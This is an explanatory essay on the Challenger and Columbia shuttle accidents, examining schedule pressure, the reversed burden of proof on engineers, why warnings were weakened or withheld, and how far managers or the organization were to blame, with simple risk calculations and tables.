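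Staff thought the Node 2 date was realistic when NASA set it. Then technical problems grounded the shuttles in the summer of 2002, and other delays used up the spare time. NASA now had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Discovery was out of service for long-term maintenance, so managers decided to refit Columbia as soon as it returned from STS-107 and send it to the station in October 2003. STS-107 was a science mission that did not go to the station, but delaying it would now threaten the Node 2 date. The plan ended with four station flights in five months. That was close to the pace of 1985, which the Rogers Commission criticized as too fast even though NASA then had four orbiters.

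O'Keefe received monthly briefings from the shuttle and station program managers, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days to spare before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver with a clock counting down to the launch. Employees found it funny because they did not think NASA could meet the date. By December 2002 the program managers largely agreed. They told O'Keefe that the most probable launch date was between 19 March and 19 April, but on the same slide they kept 19 February as the target. To get closer to that date, they had workers come in over the winter holidays, planned a third shift at Kennedy and cut back some tests.

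### Did the deadline affect the foam decisions?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board received several unsolicited comments from NASA staff about pressure to meet the date. One employee could not understand why "at all costs we were marching to this date". Another doubted that people had enough time to work on problems properly. A third thought the schedule probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to. But when the Board asked about undue pressure, some of NASA's senior managers firmly denied it. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, put the contrast more strongly, saying that every manager denied schedule pressure and that "to a person" the workers reported a lot of it (quoted in Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

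The Board sided with the workers, and the briefing slides and the screen saver support its view. The managers may have been sincere, because people who set a deadline do not necessarily feel pressured by it. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), a reporter asked O'Keefe whether he felt accountable, since he had often mentioned the February 2004 date. He answered "Absolutely" and said he felt accountable for everything that happened at the agency.

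It is harder to show that schedule pressure changed the decisions about foam. The Board wrote that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the STS-112 strike, but its formal finding said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" their decisions. The case for an influence rests mostly on timing. Declaring the strike an in-flight anomaly could have delayed STS-113. If that flight had slipped past early December, the crew it was due to bring home would have exceeded the 180-day limit for a stay on the station, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Managers refused to declare an anomaly, although NASA had done so after every other bipod foam loss it had noticed.

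But NASA had been flying with unsolved foam problems for two decades before the Node 2 date was set. It launched with a foam anomaly still open in 1992 and kept flying with another open after 1997. Classifying the STS-112 foam loss as an anomaly might not have delayed STS-113 either, since the Integration Office had once closed an anomaly by relabeling it two days before a launch. The habit of flying with foam problems is enough to explain why managers were not alarmed by the STS-112 loss. The deadline helps to explain why they gave it a weaker label than before and let the due date slip past two flights.

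The schedule's influence was clearest after the foam hit Columbia. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next flight, STS-114. While Columbia was in orbit, she looked up the slides from the STS-113 review, which she had attended, and wrote to Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". According to SpaceRef, she later told reporters that she had asked for that rationale and for information about the foam loss on STS-87. The Board concluded that most of her questions about the strike concerned what it meant for STS-114 rather than what to do for Columbia.

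## What changes when engineers must prove that a flight is unsafe?

At a Flight Readiness Review, the people who wanted to fly had to show that their hardware was ready. In principle, the shuttle stayed on the ground if they could not, so an engineer with a doubt only had to point to a gap in the case for flying. When the burden of proof is reversed, the flight goes ahead unless somebody shows that it is unsafe, and gaps in the evidence count against the engineer. The Rogers Commission thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof over the ice on Challenger's launch pad, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it had done so over the foam strike. Thiokol's engineers said the same thing happened to them over the seals.

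### The seals

Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that, as a colleague had put it, the determination at the telephone conference was to launch, and it was up to the engineers "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Boisjoly called this the total reverse of a normal preflight discussion. When a commissioner asked where the pressure had come from, he cited comments by NASA staff at Marshall and Kennedy.

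Robert Lund, who presented the advice against launching and then joined in withdrawing it, gave a similar account from the managers' side. He said Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he argued that nobody knew how far below 53°F the seals could safely go, but Marshall did not accept this as a reason not to launch. George Hardy said he was appalled, which made Lund wonder what he had missed. Thiokol's group then looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said. He realized only some days later that "the roles kind of switched", and thought he should have noticed at the time.

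Richard Feynman asked Boisjoly whether he had been trying to prove that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman replied that he could not have done it, because the seals in five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail. Even an engineer who understood the joint perfectly could have offered only a probability. Statisticians who later reanalyzed the flight data put the chance of a catastrophe at 31°F at about 13 percent. A launch can be far too dangerous and still be likely to succeed, so engineers should not have to prove that it will fail.

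Hardy testified that the discussion resembled many others about flight readiness, and that the questions were penetrating but nobody was stopped from speaking. Hard questions are part of a review, and Hardy had also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. The rule had not changed, and a contractor's refusal could still stop a launch. But Thiokol's managers came to think they needed a much stronger reason to refuse.

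Nobody pressed as hard for proof that the flight was safe. Commissioner Arthur Walker later asked Lawrence Mulloy for the lowest temperature at which Thiokol had qualified the putty and O-rings together, and the coldest test Mulloy could name was one at 40°F on a development motor. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at launch. Under the normal rule that a flight must be shown to be safe, that gap was a reason to wait.

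### The ice on the launch pad

The cold also caused a separate problem, ice at the pad. Workers let the water run slowly to keep the pipes from freezing, something NASA had never done before. In the wind and cold, the water formed large amounts of ice on the service tower beside the shuttle. If ice hit the orbiter at liftoff, it could damage the heat-resistant tiles.

Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had only the early morning to study the ice. Its engineers in California thought the wind would carry falling ice clear of the orbiter and onto the launch platform. They were less sure what would happen to the ice on the platform when the engines lit, or whether the air drawn in by the boosters would pull ice toward the vehicle. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, telephoned his managers in Florida shortly before the Mission Management Team met at 9 a.m. He said Rockwell could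 not recommend launching, and told them to make sure NASA knew the company thought it was unsafe.

Rockwell gave NASA a weaker message. Robert Glaysher, one of the two Rockwell vice presidents at the meeting, testified that he first said Rockwell "could not 100 percent assure that it is safe to fly" and then changed this to "cannot assure". The other, Martin Cioffoletti, told Arnold Aldrich that Rockwell did not have the data to be sure that nothing would strike the vehicle. He assumed Aldrich understood that Rockwell was not approving the launch. In California, John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, told Johnson's director of engineering that serious damage was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it would not happen. Peller said he never used the words "no-go".

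Horace Lamberth, who directed shuttle engineering at Kennedy, said Rockwell's statement "just didn't come across" like the company's usual safety objections. Aldrich recalled Glaysher saying that the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. By Aldrich's account, Glaysher did not dispute NASA's analysis or ask for a delay.

Engineers at NASA's Kennedy and Houston centers had separately calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter, and Kennedy's engineers found that this held even if the wind rose from 10 knots to 15. NASA's orbiter project manager added that if the calculations were badly wrong, only light ice would hit the orbiter, at a shallow angle, and the damage would at most require repairs. He and Lamberth also thought that ice bouncing off the platform was not a concern. The three NASA engineering managers whom Aldrich consulted all recommended going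 ahead with the launch.

The ice is therefore a weaker example of reversal than the seals, because NASA had positive evidence of safety. But Rockwell's words meant different things depending on who had to prove what. Peller said he had told NASA that Rockwell could not prove the launch was safe, and "normally that's what we were asked to do". That statement amounts to a refusal if a contractor has to show that its vehicle is safe, but it sounds like a "maybe" to a manager waiting for evidence of danger. Major General Donald Kutyna told Petrone that in the launch conferences he had attended, people had to answer "go" or "no-go". Aldrich polled Rockwell's two vice presidents, but he accepted a qualified answer.

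The Rogers Commission criticized both Rockwell and NASA. It found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and hard to read as advice against launching, and noted that the company raised no further objection after the meeting. But Rockwell had clearly told NASA that the effect of the ice was unknown. The Commission called the decision to launch questionable and said that NASA seemed to expect Rockwell to show that launching was dangerous. It determined that ice did not cause the accident but still thought the launch inadvisable, partly because ice covered the crew's emergency escape route, which it said the astronauts should have known about.

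### Images of Columbia's wing

The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who analyzed the foam strike on Columbia, wanted images of the left wing from the Defense Department's satellites or telescopes. Without the images, the engineers could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Managers asked the team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but did not explain how. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers "had to prove unequivocally that a safety-of-flight issue existed" before managers would seek images. The Board noted that only the images could help them prove this.

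The circular reasoning continued late into the mission. On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, accepted the Defense Department's offer of images, but only if taking them did not interfere with other work. He gave them low priority because the Mission Management Team had already concluded that the foam strike was not a safety-of-flight issue, and nobody took any.

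Managers also set an unreasonable standard by demanding less evidence for reassurance than for warnings. A tile expert told them early on that the damage would only need maintenance. He had done no analysis and lacked the expertise to judge damage to the wing's carbon panels, but managers sought no other opinion. The worried engineers needed numbers, and theirs came from Crater, a mathematical tool for predicting impact damage. The piece of foam was 400 times larger than the pieces used to validate Crater. The tool predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers themselves discounted this result. They argued that Crater usually predicted too much damage, although nobody had checked whether this was true for such a large piece.

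The Board traced the reversed burden of proof partly to past approvals. Flight Readiness Reviews had repeatedly accepted O-ring erosion and foam strikes on the basis of incomplete analysis and too little testing, so engineers with a new concern had to overturn those decisions. Because the program considered the problems settled, it had not paid for tests that might have given the engineers evidence. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on how safety work can fail to change beliefs, explains the danger. In organizational theories of accidents, prevention depends on people realizing early that a situation they thought was safe is unsafe. The paper gives the example of the Mann Gulch fire, in which thirteen firefighters died after the crew initially thought they could put it out by the next morning.

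### How the default decides

A simple rule shows why it matters who has to prove what. Let p be the extra chance of losing the shuttle by launching now instead of waiting, L the cost of losing it, and C the cost of waiting. Launching now adds an average cost of p × L, so it is worthwhile only if p × L is less than C. In other words:

p < C / L

The thresholds below use $12 billion for the loss L. This is a 1992 White House advisory committee's estimate, cited by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, of the cost of recovering from the Challenger accident, including a replacement orbiter. It leaves out the value of the seven lives lost, so the real threshold for p was lower. The delay costs in the table are assumptions, chosen to show a wide range.

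| Assumed cost of a delay | Highest extra risk worth taking (C/L) | Flights in a row without a loss needed to show the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 2,400 | About 7,200 |
| $50 million | 1 in 240 | About 720 |
| $500 million | 1 in 24 | About 70 |

The last column uses a 95 percent confidence level and assumes that every flight carries the same risk. If the chance of a loss is p on each flight, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle to a booster failure. The highest risk per flight that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is:

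p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record therefore ruled out only risks above about 12 percent and was consistent with a risk close to zero. Mulloy could not use the 24 successes to show that the risk was below any of the thresholds in the table, nor could Thiokol's engineers use them to show that it was above. With such evidence, NASA waits if somebody must show that a launch is safe and launches if somebody must show that it is dangerous. Thiokol first advised against launching, then recommended it about two hours later without having run any new tests.

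The calculation doesn't account for changes in conditions. None of the 24 flights had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F, so the flight record by itself set no upper limit on the risk of launching at 29°F. The calculation also counts only lost vehicles, not near misses. Seal damage was much more common on the cold flights, which was a good reason to wait even though every seal had held.

The rule also puts the cost of a delay (C) and the loss from an accident (L) on the same scale, although they fall on different people. NASA and its customers would have paid for a delay, while the astronauts risked their lives. According to the Board, Challenger's crew heard that the cold was not a problem, and Columbia's crew heard the same about the foam strike.

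Managers also have options besides launching and waiting. Columbia's managers could have obtained images of the wing. If q is the chance that the damage was fatal, r is the chance that knowing about it would have saved the crew, and L now stands for the loss of the crew, the images were worth up to q × r × L. If q was 1 in 100 and r was 1 in 10, that is a thousandth of the value of seven lives, which is a lot for a set of images. A NASA study for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible if managers had known about the damage within the first week. This contradicts what NASA managers told the Board, that they could not have done anything about the damage, which amounts to setting r at zero.

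### The case for accepting unproven risks

The table also supports the managers in one respect. If a delay cost $50 million, NASA would have needed about 720 flights without a loss to show that the risk was low enough, and the shuttle flew only 135 times. Nobody could have proved that the booster would work even on a warm day. Every launch involved some risk that nobody could measure, so if NASA had grounded the shuttle until somebody proved it safe, it would never have flown.

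A manager can err by launching a shuttle that fails or by holding back one that would have flown safely. Unless the evidence improves, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. False alarms take time and money, and they can damage an engineer's credibility, so that managers give the next warning less attention.

When a shuttle is lost, everyone learns that launching was a mistake, but after a delay, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had launched. Managers see the delay's drawbacks but not any accident it may have prevented. Even if engineers are right to be cautious, a manager who judges them by results alone may come to think they worry too much. If NASA had waited for the ice on Challenger's pad to melt, the delay might have looked unnecessary because the ice turned out to be harmless, even though waiting would also have given the seals time to warm up.

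In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, suggested that NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety office should each hold a "key" to a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body that could halt launch preparations or intervene after launch. Requiring all three keys would make a dangerous launch less likely but would also block more safe ones. For example, if each keyholder, judging independently, wrongly approved 20 percent of dangerous launches and wrongly blocked 10 percent of safe ones, the three together would approve 0.8 percent of dangerous launches and block about 27 percent of safe ones.

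| Keys needed to launch | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% |

With these numbers, the third key prevents most of the remaining dangerous launches but also blocks more safe ones. If a delay costs $5 million and a loss $12 billion, the third key is worth having when more than about one planned launch in 950 is dangerous. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, which would easily justify the third key, but managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would not. So people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about how many safeguards are worth paying for.

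The benefit of requiring two approvals also depends on the approvers judging independently, which Marshall and Thiokol did not do. Marshall relied on Thiokol's recommendation, and Thiokol changed it after Marshall objected, so their two approvals may have been little better than one.

### A workable burden of proof

NASA already handled some of these cases well by setting limits in advance. When crosswinds stopped the launch on 27 January, nobody had to prove that an emergency landing would end in a crash, because the wind exceeded NASA's limit.

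Thiokol's engineers had no such limit for seal temperature, and Mulloy objected to their proposing one the night before a launch. A workable rule would treat any condition in which the hardware had neither flown nor passed tests as a reason to hold the launch, even if no specific limit covered it. An engineer would need to show that the condition was new and explain how it could cause serious harm. Boisjoly could do both for the cold seals, and Rockwell could do the same for the ice.

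The people who wanted to launch would then have to make a case for flying in those conditions. They would have to say how large the risk might be and why it was worth taking to avoid a delay, though they would not need absolute proof. Mulloy could have offered his cold-gas tests as part of that case. If the case remained inconclusive, NASA would wait until a stated condition was met, such as seals at 53°F. A false alarm would therefore delay the launch only until then.

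A request for information should require less evidence than a claim that a flight is unsafe. Columbia's engineers should have needed only a plausible reason to think that images could change what managers did next.

Requiring those who want to launch to prove that a flight is safe is not enough if their arguments are one-sided. The National Research Council's 1988 audit, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes, found that NASA's reasons for keeping components that did not meet its requirements seemed "biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'" and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary. Fifteen years later the Board found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis. Reviewers therefore need to question reassurances, even from experts they trust, as closely as warnings. The Board also objected to the shuttle program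 paying for the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

Finally, managers should treat "we cannot assure that it is safe" as a "no". Aldrich could still have decided that NASA's own calculations about the ice were good enough to justify launching, but he would have known that he was overruling the company that built the orbiter.

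## Why did some engineers stay silent?

Not all of the engineers were silent, though accounts of the accidents sometimes describe them that way. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against Challenger's launch by telephone and again in Thiokol's caucus, but managers overruled them. Other people's warnings were weakened before they reached the managers making the decision, and some people shared their doubts only with colleagues and immediate bosses. A few people had all three experiences within days.

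### Warnings that managers overruled

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he stopped arguing because he believed managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide against him, and he saw no point in doing more once he had given his view. Nobody polled him or asked him to help write the reasons for launching. Afterwards, according to the Online Ethics Center's *The Explosion of the Challenger*, he went back to his office and wrote in his notebook that he sincerely hoped the launch would not end in a catastrophe.

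Marshall's managers could not hear Thiokol's caucus. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, reports that they did not know that Thiokol's top managers were in the room or had overruled the engineers. Marshall's managers had heard the engineers' case earlier in the evening, but nobody told them that Boisjoly and Thompson still believed it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images of the wing during Columbia's flight. On 17 January, Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed launch images, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy. On 21 January, a contractor's manager telephoned a request to Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration at Johnson. The same day, Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer in Johnson's structural engineering division and co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his own management. He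 asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" and warned that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable "to horrible".

Hale and Austin asked the Defense Department for images without first checking with Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. When she found out, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. None of them did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

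Ham later told reporters that she had spent much of that day trying to find out who wanted the images, and that "It never, never came up" (Wald and Schwartz, 2003, *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*). The Board noted that she never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analyzing the strike. The team's members took the cancellation as an answer to their own request, though it was only partly a response to them.

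### Warnings that lost their force

On the night before Challenger's launch, Allan McDonald argued forcefully with Marshall's managers at Kennedy, but on the conference call he made only a technical comment, which George Hardy took as support for launching. Rockwell's managers were also unclear in what they said about the ice.

The Columbia engineers' doubts were largely lost on their way to senior managers on the morning of 24 January. At 7 a.m. the Debris Assessment Team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for Mission Control. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know exactly where the foam had hit, and that it was using its damage model far outside the range of data behind the model. At 8 a.m. McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team without the charts, though he mentioned "a lot of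 uncertainty". He said the analysis did not predict a burn-through, in which the heat of re-entry would get through the orbiter's metal skin. Ham asked whether that meant there would be no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace, and McCormack answered "Right". Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

McCormack accurately reported the engineers' conclusion that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but he left out most of the reasons for doubting it. Edward Tufte told Wald and Schwartz that this was "like a double filtering", because the summary lines on the slides that Boeing, a NASA contractor, had made for the team's briefing were already more confident than the analysis beneath them.

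Robert Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, worried that heat might have damaged the landing gear, and he simulated landings with two flat tires. He found them survivable but very serious. He sent the worst results only to his managers and a few engineers at Johnson, and the reassuring ones to a wider group that included Rocha. The Board said it was disappointed that he did this. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Worker Says E-Mails Misinterpreted* reports that Daugherty disputed that managers had overlooked a warning from him. He had written in his e-mails that he would bail out before letting a loved one land like that, but he was writing about the landing and had not predicted that the orbiter would break up.

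### The doubts at Marshall

At least two Marshall engineers thought it was too cold to launch Challenger, but neither said so during the prelaunch teleconference. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Keith Coates, a former chief engineer for the booster motor, had raised concerns about the cold with project officials beforehand. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his boss, John McCarty, and the boosters' chief engineer, Jim Smith, that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and did not think NASA should launch. The next morning he told a colleague that the astronauts had no more than a fifty-fifty chance.

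Coates later said that he did not "lay down on the tracks" because he had no formal responsibility for the decision. Powers said he had told his boss, and that an engineer does not override his chain of command. McCarty said he was in no position to judge whether the concern was valid, and that Powers could have spoken for himself. Each left the matter to someone else, so Hardy, the senior engineer on the call in Huntsville, never heard that anyone on his own staff agreed with Thiokol.

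Powers and Coates had both spoken to someone, but they stopped short of contradicting a senior manager in front of others. Hardy had already said he was appalled. Lawrence Wear, who ran the motor project, called Marshall "an open world" where anyone could recommend anything if they could "stand the heat", but he conceded that people might quiet down once the boss had spoken.

Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer who had criticized the joint's design since 1977, described it differently. He told investigators that he felt free to telephone anybody at any level and had done so many times. His testimony is important evidence because he was a persistent critic. But he was describing years of technical argument, in which he could try again the next week, whereas Powers had only one evening to speak up.

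On Thiokol's side, the Online Ethics Center lists Jack Kapp, who had countersigned Boisjoly's 1985 memo, among those who said nothing on the call. By Robert Lund's account, Kapp agreed with the decision. Without a vote, silence alone cannot show who agreed and who objected. Robert Ebeling's opposition is clearer. He had raised the alarm that afternoon but did not confront the managers that night. A passenger in his car the next morning recalled him beating his hands on the dashboard and saying that Challenger would blow up, according to Michigan Public (2026). Ten years later he said on television that he should have done more.

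### The e-mail Rocha did not send

On 22 January 2003, after learning that the shuttle program would not seek images, Rocha drafted a message calling this "the wrong (and bordering on irresponsible) answer". He warned that severe damage in the worst place could present "potentially grave hazards". He cited the NASA posters that told staff "If it's not safe, say so", and wrote that the situation was that serious. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

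When the Board asked why, he said he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the need for images with his manager, Paul Shack, and would defer to management's judgment.

Rocha's silence may have been slightly less complete than it usually sounds. Spaceflight Now reported that his draft email listed 14 recipients, and that a handwritten note on it said he had discussed its contents with engineers and managers. Nobody has established how many, or how senior they were. The published texts of the draft also differ. In the Board's version, Rocha admits that the team might not reach confident answers "without additional images". SpaceRef's *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (2003) has "even with additional images", which fits the rest of his sentence better. On that reading, he claimed only that the team could not settle the question without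 more images, not that the images would settle it.

Rocha had another chance to seek images of Columbia the next day, when Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue them through her own channels. He declined because program managers would still have to agree, and he thought the team could not change their minds without definitive data. Conte and a colleague raised the request anyway with a flight director, LeRoy Cain, who checked and then wrote that he considered it "a dead issue". That afternoon the Debris Assessment Team discussed putting a slide about the images into its briefing, but dropped the idea.

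Rocha later told ABC television that he regretted not speaking up at the Mission Management Team's meeting. By 26 January, he had talked to Boeing's analysts and felt better about their work. He e-mailed his managers that the last damage case showed no threat to the flight, and that he believed they had given Ham the impression two days earlier that the analysis was complete. McCormack replied that he would correct it. So Rocha could point out a problem when he had a result to report, but on the images he had only missing information.

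### Two theories of silence

In a 2000 article, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described what they called organizational silence, in which many employees withhold concerns because they think speaking up is useless or risky. They traced it to managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best, and to the procedures those managers set up. Their explanation implies that many employees will avoid raising the same subject with managers while discussing it among themselves, and that managers will mistake the silence for agreement.

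The theory fits much of what happened. Columbia's engineers kept exchanging worried e-mails after they stopped asking for images. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Rogers Commission that he had understood that Thiokol and Marshall had "a unanimous position". Rocha's reply to Conte clearly expressed a sense of futility. But the theory describes a settled climate, and the engineers in both cases spoke up at first. Thiokol's staff sent blunt memos to a vice president in 1985, and Columbia's engineers asked for images by three routes. They fell quiet after a refusal, which suggests that they concluded then that asking was useless, whatever they had believed before.

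Amy Edmondson, who studies teams, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that nobody will embarrass or punish a member for taking an interpersonal risk, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting a colleague. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety were more willing to ask for help and discuss errors. Because the belief belongs to a team, the same person may speak up in one group and stay quiet in another.

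That is what happened to Powers and to Rocha, who argued with a tile expert about a burn-through on re-entry but said nothing in front of Ham. There is also some direct evidence of fear, though it is thin because it comes from one unnamed engineer and one consultant with a book on the subject. The shuttle engineer told Wald and Schwartz that at NASA "the humiliation factor always runs high". The consultant, Joseph Grenny, who worked with NASA contractors, told them that the companies called waiting for somebody else to raise a problem first "NASA Chicken".

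The people whose silence matters most gave a reason other than fear. Powers and Rocha both cited the chain of command, and Coates said he did not have responsibility. They may have been embarrassed to admit to fear, but their explanation also deserves to be taken at face value, because it explains the silence of people whom fear does not. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about a possible request for images and said he would defer to shuttle management. Nobody could easily have humiliated him, but he apparently thought the decision belonged to somebody else. Reassuring staff that they will not suffer for speaking up does little to change that belief.

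Milliken and Edmondson each co-wrote a chapter on Columbia for *Organization at the Limit* (2005), edited by William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun. Milliken and her co-authors examined the barriers to interpreting and passing on signs of trouble. Edmondson and her co-authors treated the flight as a "recovery window", the time between a threat and the harm it may cause, and argued that managers should use this time to explore an ambiguous threat instead of waiting for it to become clear. Nobody had measured psychological safety in the Mission Management Team in January 2003, so these explanations were fitted to a known outcome.

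Groupthink is a third common label. Lawrence Mulloy himself told a Senate committee that NASA "got into a group-think about this problem", and *The Challenger Accident* calls the teleconference a classic case. The label fits the years in which managers got used to erosion better than it fits the teleconference, where the group argued for two hours and did not suppress disagreement, at least until the last few minutes.

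### What speaking up cost

Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to other duties after they testified. Charles Locke, the company's chief executive, explained the moves to the House Committee on Science and Technology in June 1986. He said that McDonald had been candid but harsh about NASA, that the company wanted him in a job where he would deal with the agency less, and that it had similar worries about Boisjoly. Locke denied intending to punish them, admitted that Thiokol had not thought enough about how the moves would look, and apologized for remarks he had made to the press. By then McDonald was leading the redesign of the joint.

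Boisjoly did not return to his old career. He became a forensic engineer and gave more than 550 talks. In his résumé, which the Online Ethics Center reprints, he offers a lecture on recovering from "a destroyed career" and being blackballed by the industry. He received the American Association for the Advancement of Science's award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988, and a certificate of appreciation from NASA for helping the investigation.

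None of this had happened by 27 January 1986, so it cannot explain why people kept quiet that day. It could have deterred engineers from speaking up in 2003, though Rocha did not mention it. The discouragement engineers met before the decisions was milder. Jerry Peoples, a Marshall engineer, said that managers listened politely to briefings on the O-rings and sometimes seemed bored. When Boeing's analysts asked why they were working so hard if managers already thought the damage minor, the tile expert Calvin Schomburg told them that they were new and would learn from the exercise. After Ham stopped the image request, a NASA liaison wrote to the military that "the one problem" identified was a need for better coordination, and asked that future requests go through official channels. CBS News found an e-mail that gave fear of having "cried wolf" as a reason for withdrawing the request.

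Thiokol had more to lose than its engineers did. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal in 1986 and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. The contract also discouraged candor because Thiokol could get extra money for fixing the joint only by filing a formal change request, which meant admitting that its design had failed. Thiokol paid for the work itself, and Marshall's officials said they never saw the engineers' alarmed memos of 1985.

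### "In no way restrained"

The managers said that anyone could have spoken. Hardy testified that anybody who wanted to make a point on the call "was in no way restrained from doing so", and Stanley Reinartz said that all parties had been able to express their views. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers* reported that Lucas told reporters he did not think the process was flawed. No witness described a manager at Marshall ordering anyone to be quiet, and Reinartz asked for dissent before the call ended.

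But he asked at about 11 p.m., after Thiokol had given its official recommendation. To object, Boisjoly would have had to contradict his own vice president in front of the company's customer. Hardy consulted some of his senior advisers while Thiokol was off the line, and none disagreed with him. But he had already announced his opinion, and he did not poll the rest of his engineers.

In the 24 January meeting, Ham mostly asked questions that suggested an answer for McCormack to confirm, such as "It would be a turnaround issue only?" Before the discussion began, a manager reported that he had told the crew there were "no concerns". When people on the telephone said they could not hear Schomburg, Ham summed up his view in a sentence and asked, "Alright, any questions on that?"

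She had received a franker reply two days earlier, when she wrote to Austin and another manager with a specific question. She asked whether they could say that foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Austin began his answer with "NO" and explained how damage from foam could destroy the vehicle.

On 27 January Doug Drewry, a structural engineering manager at Johnson, called Rocha and several other engineers to his office and asked whether they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. They all said yes. Most of Johnson's structural engineers still wanted pictures of the wing, and the engineers in the room knew it, but the Board's account does not record Drewry asking about that.

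## Were the managers at fault, or the organization?

In both cases the managers could point to engineers who had agreed with them, or who had said nothing when asked for objections. So people who have studied the accidents disagree about how much blame the managers deserve. Some think that individuals hid information or put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thinks that the way NASA worked led ordinary, rule-abiding people to make both decisions. Much of the disagreement is over what the managers believed about the danger.

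### Withheld information or poor judgment

The Rogers Commission blamed Challenger's launch on a flawed process in which doubts about the seals did not reach the people at the top. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which also investigated in 1986, found that the Flight Readiness Reviews had worked as designed but "cannot be expected to prevent a flight because of a design flaw" that project managers had already accepted, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes it. On that view, the engineering judgment was wrong, and reporting it accurately to senior managers would not have corrected it.

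Some of the record supports the House committee. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, and James Abrahamson, who ran space flight at headquarters, attended a readiness review in March 1984 at which Marshall and Thiokol explained why they accepted erosion. Both men agreed with the reasons but also asked for work on the joints. They left NASA that spring, and headquarters stopped pressing for it. Headquarters heard the history of the erosion again in August 1985 and let flights continue.

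But Marshall did leave things out. Before the August briefing it apparently told Thiokol to delete from its conclusions a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Flight 61-B came back in December 1985 with erosion in both nozzle joints, and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, told headquarters that there had been no flight anomalies. He later explained that because the program had "accepted and indeed expected" erosion, it no longer counted as an anomaly. That explanation is believable, but the deleted sentence is harder to excuse. Marshall's managers had seen erosion on warm flights too and did not think temperature mattered, so they may have believed they were removing an error, but the deletion kept headquarters from judging for itself.

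### Did managers knowingly gamble?

Several early books about Challenger treated the launch almost as a crime, and Thiokol's managers did have a commercial motive. Congressional investigators found that the company's contract gave it no incentive to spend money on problems it thought unlikely to destroy a shuttle. Vaughan calculated in an earlier article, quoted in *The Challenger Accident*, that Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record. NASA was considering a fee of $75 million, close to the maximum, despite the damaged O-rings. The Commission overlooked that NASA had also announced bidding rules for a second supplier of booster motors on 26 December 1985, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly a month before the launch.

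Morton Thiokol's managers had a reason to please NASA, their customer, but this does not show that any of them thought the launch would probably fail. Their company's contract also carried a large penalty for losing a mission, so a manager who expected the booster seals to fail would have had a strong commercial reason to delay.

NASA's response to other faults is also evidence against the idea that managers knowingly gambled. NASA repeatedly stopped flying when it recognized a clear threat to the vehicle. Vaughan mentions a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions wiring faults and cracked parts in the propellant lines, which grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months. Some of those delays used up the spare time before the Node 2 deadline. The managers who flew with loose foam were therefore willing to miss dates for problems they took seriously.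 The schedule may still have influenced which problems they took seriously, since a fault whose danger was unclear could not hold up a launch the way a crack could.

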